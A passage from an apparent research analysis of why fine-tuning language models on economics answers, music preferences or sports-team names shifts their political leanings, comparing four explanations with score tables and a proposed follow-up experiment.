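| Environment and nature | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Education | −0.02 | −0.32 |

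Training on the think-tank texts also had almost no effect on everyday subjects, with an average shift of about −0.02 for the right-leaning texts and +0.03 for the left-leaning ones. This is easier to explain if the model infers a person from the texts it is trained on, since a glossary of tax terms conveys no particular personality, while the country fan's answers convey plenty of personality. But many glossary entries may have had little slant to learn, and the two datasets differ in length and subject.

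Nobody has measured whether the overlaps between features in GPT-4.1 match the subjects that shifted, because outsiders can't see its activations. Zhang and colleagues' "general political neurons" don't show which explanation is right, since they could carry a political character, a general left-right feature or many overlapping features.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because a model could represent a conservative country fan as one more feature that overlaps with the music it learned. They differ on whether the shifts on policing, parenting and food all depend on that one feature. If they do, removing it should undo all of them, whereas if each subject has its own overlap with country music, removing any one feature should undo only some.

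### Word association

The best evidence for word association is that economics training changed how often GPT-4.1 chose to turn right, or chose "starboard" over "port". The effect is real, but it probably explains little of the political spread.

When the right-leaning economics answers were in ChatGPT's tone, the average shift on everyday subjects nearly disappeared, as the previous section described, but the preference for right-hand directions remained. Across all the direction questions, the original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, compared with 54% after training on academic answers and 55% after training on answers in ChatGPT's tone. If the same word associations had caused both effects, both should have shrunk.

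The replication on Gemma 3 12B shows a similar separation. Its score on questions about literal left and right moved by at most 0.024 after any fine-tuning, although several trained models clearly differed in their political choices. The comparison is imperfect because a grader scored Gemma's answers for political lean and might have missed a slight preference for turning right.

Even the change in directions may depend more on political associations than on links between words. The instructions for writing the economics answers banned partisan buzzwords, so the examples gave the model few chances to learn a link between market economics and the phrase "right-wing". More likely, the answers activated something the model already connected with the political right, which in turn favoured the word "right". A phrase such as "property rights" might have contributed, but it wouldn't explain "starboard".

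The sports experiment is further evidence against the word-association explanation. Many team names include places, and words like "Alabama" and "Texas" have a clear political leaning in American text. If strengthening such words were enough to cause the shift, the Southern model should have moved further right than the coastal one, but it did not.

### Weakened neutrality

A loss of neutrality fits the sports results best, because both models changed in similar ways and often could not explain their answers. It also fits some of the economics results. The table shows GPT-4.1's Political Compass scores after different kinds of training, where negative scores indicate left-wing or libertarian views.

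| Training answers | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Country music | +3.38 | +6.10 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.63 | −8.82 |

The balanced answers moved the model further right than the right-leaning ones did. On this questionnaire, the whole effect of the academic right-leaning answers could therefore come from training on any economics answers, whatever their slant. The original model is also so far left that almost any disturbance will tend to look like a move to the right.

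But weakened neutrality can't explain why training on left-leaning economics moved the model the other way, to the end of the economic scale, or why training on country music moved it past the centre on both scales. Training on right-leaning economics in ChatGPT's tone also moved the economic score past the centre, to +1.38, so the slant of the economics answers can matter even in that tone.

Weakened neutrality is therefore best seen as a background effect that researchers need to subtract, as Graham and colleagues' balanced version lets them do. Terry's two models partly control for each other, since the difference between Southern and coastal teams can't explain anything they share. A third model trained on foreign football clubs would show whether American teams matter at all.

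### Why music and team names had different effects

The music and sports experiments both teach a model a taste with regional and political associations, but only the music training produced a shift with a clear direction. Any of several differences between the experiments might explain this.

| | Music | Sports teams |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 different ones | The same one every time |
| Answers | A preference, often with reasons or values | A team's name |
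| Contrast | A conservative fan and a progressive one | Southern states and coastal states |
| Model | GPT-4.1, repeated on Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
| Main test | About 500 open questions | Nine ratings from 0 to 9 |

The test is probably not the reason, because the Political Compass and the Wahl-O-Mat also require short, fixed answers and still showed a large gap between the two music models. Graham and colleagues scored both questionnaires much as Terry did, from the probabilities of the model's first token.

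The choice of model may have contributed. On Gemma, training on the music answers had a much smaller effect on open questions (−0.04 for country and +0.02 for pop, indie and hip-hop). In forced choices, however, the country model picked the left-leaning answer 12% of the time and the other model 54%, compared with 39% before training. The country figure may be too low if the right-leaning answer always came first. Even so, Gemma is smaller than Terry's Qwen model, and in both cases the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, so neither small size nor this training method seems to prevent a shift in a particular direction.

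That leaves the content of the data, which I think is the most likely reason. When asked to choose between country and hip-hop, the country fan says that country's storytelling and melodies "feel real in a way hip-hop doesn't". Though the sentence is only about music, it conveys an attitude that a team name does not. The sports data also can't describe any single fan, because the favourite team changes with every example. The answers share only a region, and people in a region have varied politics.

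The regions were also a weak contrast. Florida and South Carolina are both Southern and coastal, and it is unclear from the article whether their teams appeared in both datasets. Professional teams are mostly in large cities, which tend to vote Democratic even in the South, so a list of Southern teams may have a weaker political leaning than the word "Southern" suggests.

The difference between the two experiments is evidence against word association, but it doesn't show whether the music had its effect through an inferred person or through overlapping features. Bare team names would give the model little basis for inferring a person, and they might also overlap only weakly with political features.

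### An experiment to separate them

The most useful experiment would train the model on answers from a speaker whose tastes and values are associated with different political sides. Researchers could rewrite the country-music answers so that the speaker still loves Johnny Cash but also praises trade unions and is relaxed about how children express themselves. They would then test the model on subjects the answers don't mention, such as policing and the environment. In a control version, answers of the same length and tone would recommend country and hip-hop artists at random.

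The experiment should use an open model, so the researchers can also look for the feature that changed most, as Wang and colleagues did, and remove it while the model answers. To test the role of words, they could translate the right-leaning economics answers into another language, train the model on the translations and test it in English. The table shows what each explanation predicts, relative to a model trained on suitable neutral answers.

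| Test | Inferred person | Overlapping features | Word association | Weakened neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country fan with progressive values | Moves left on most subjects | Left and right influences partly cancel out | Left and right influences partly cancel out | No difference |
| Main character feature removed from the original country model | Shifts disappear on all subjects | Shifts disappear on some subjects | Shifts mostly remain | No difference to explain |
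| Economics answers translated | Shift mostly remains | Shift mostly remains | Shift largely disappears | No difference |

Removing a random feature of similar strength would show whether any such interference reduces the shifts.

An easier test would compare how each dataset changes the model's weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different kinds of narrow harmful training change the weights in very similar directions. If training on right-leaning economics and on country music also produced similar changes, and training on cooking advice in the same tone did not, the first two datasets would probably be shifting the model's politics through a shared mechanism. Word association would then be a less likely explanation, since economics and country music use different words, but the mechanism could still be a character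 or a general right-wing feature.

Each version would also need several training runs, to show how much the political shift varies when the training examples stay the same.
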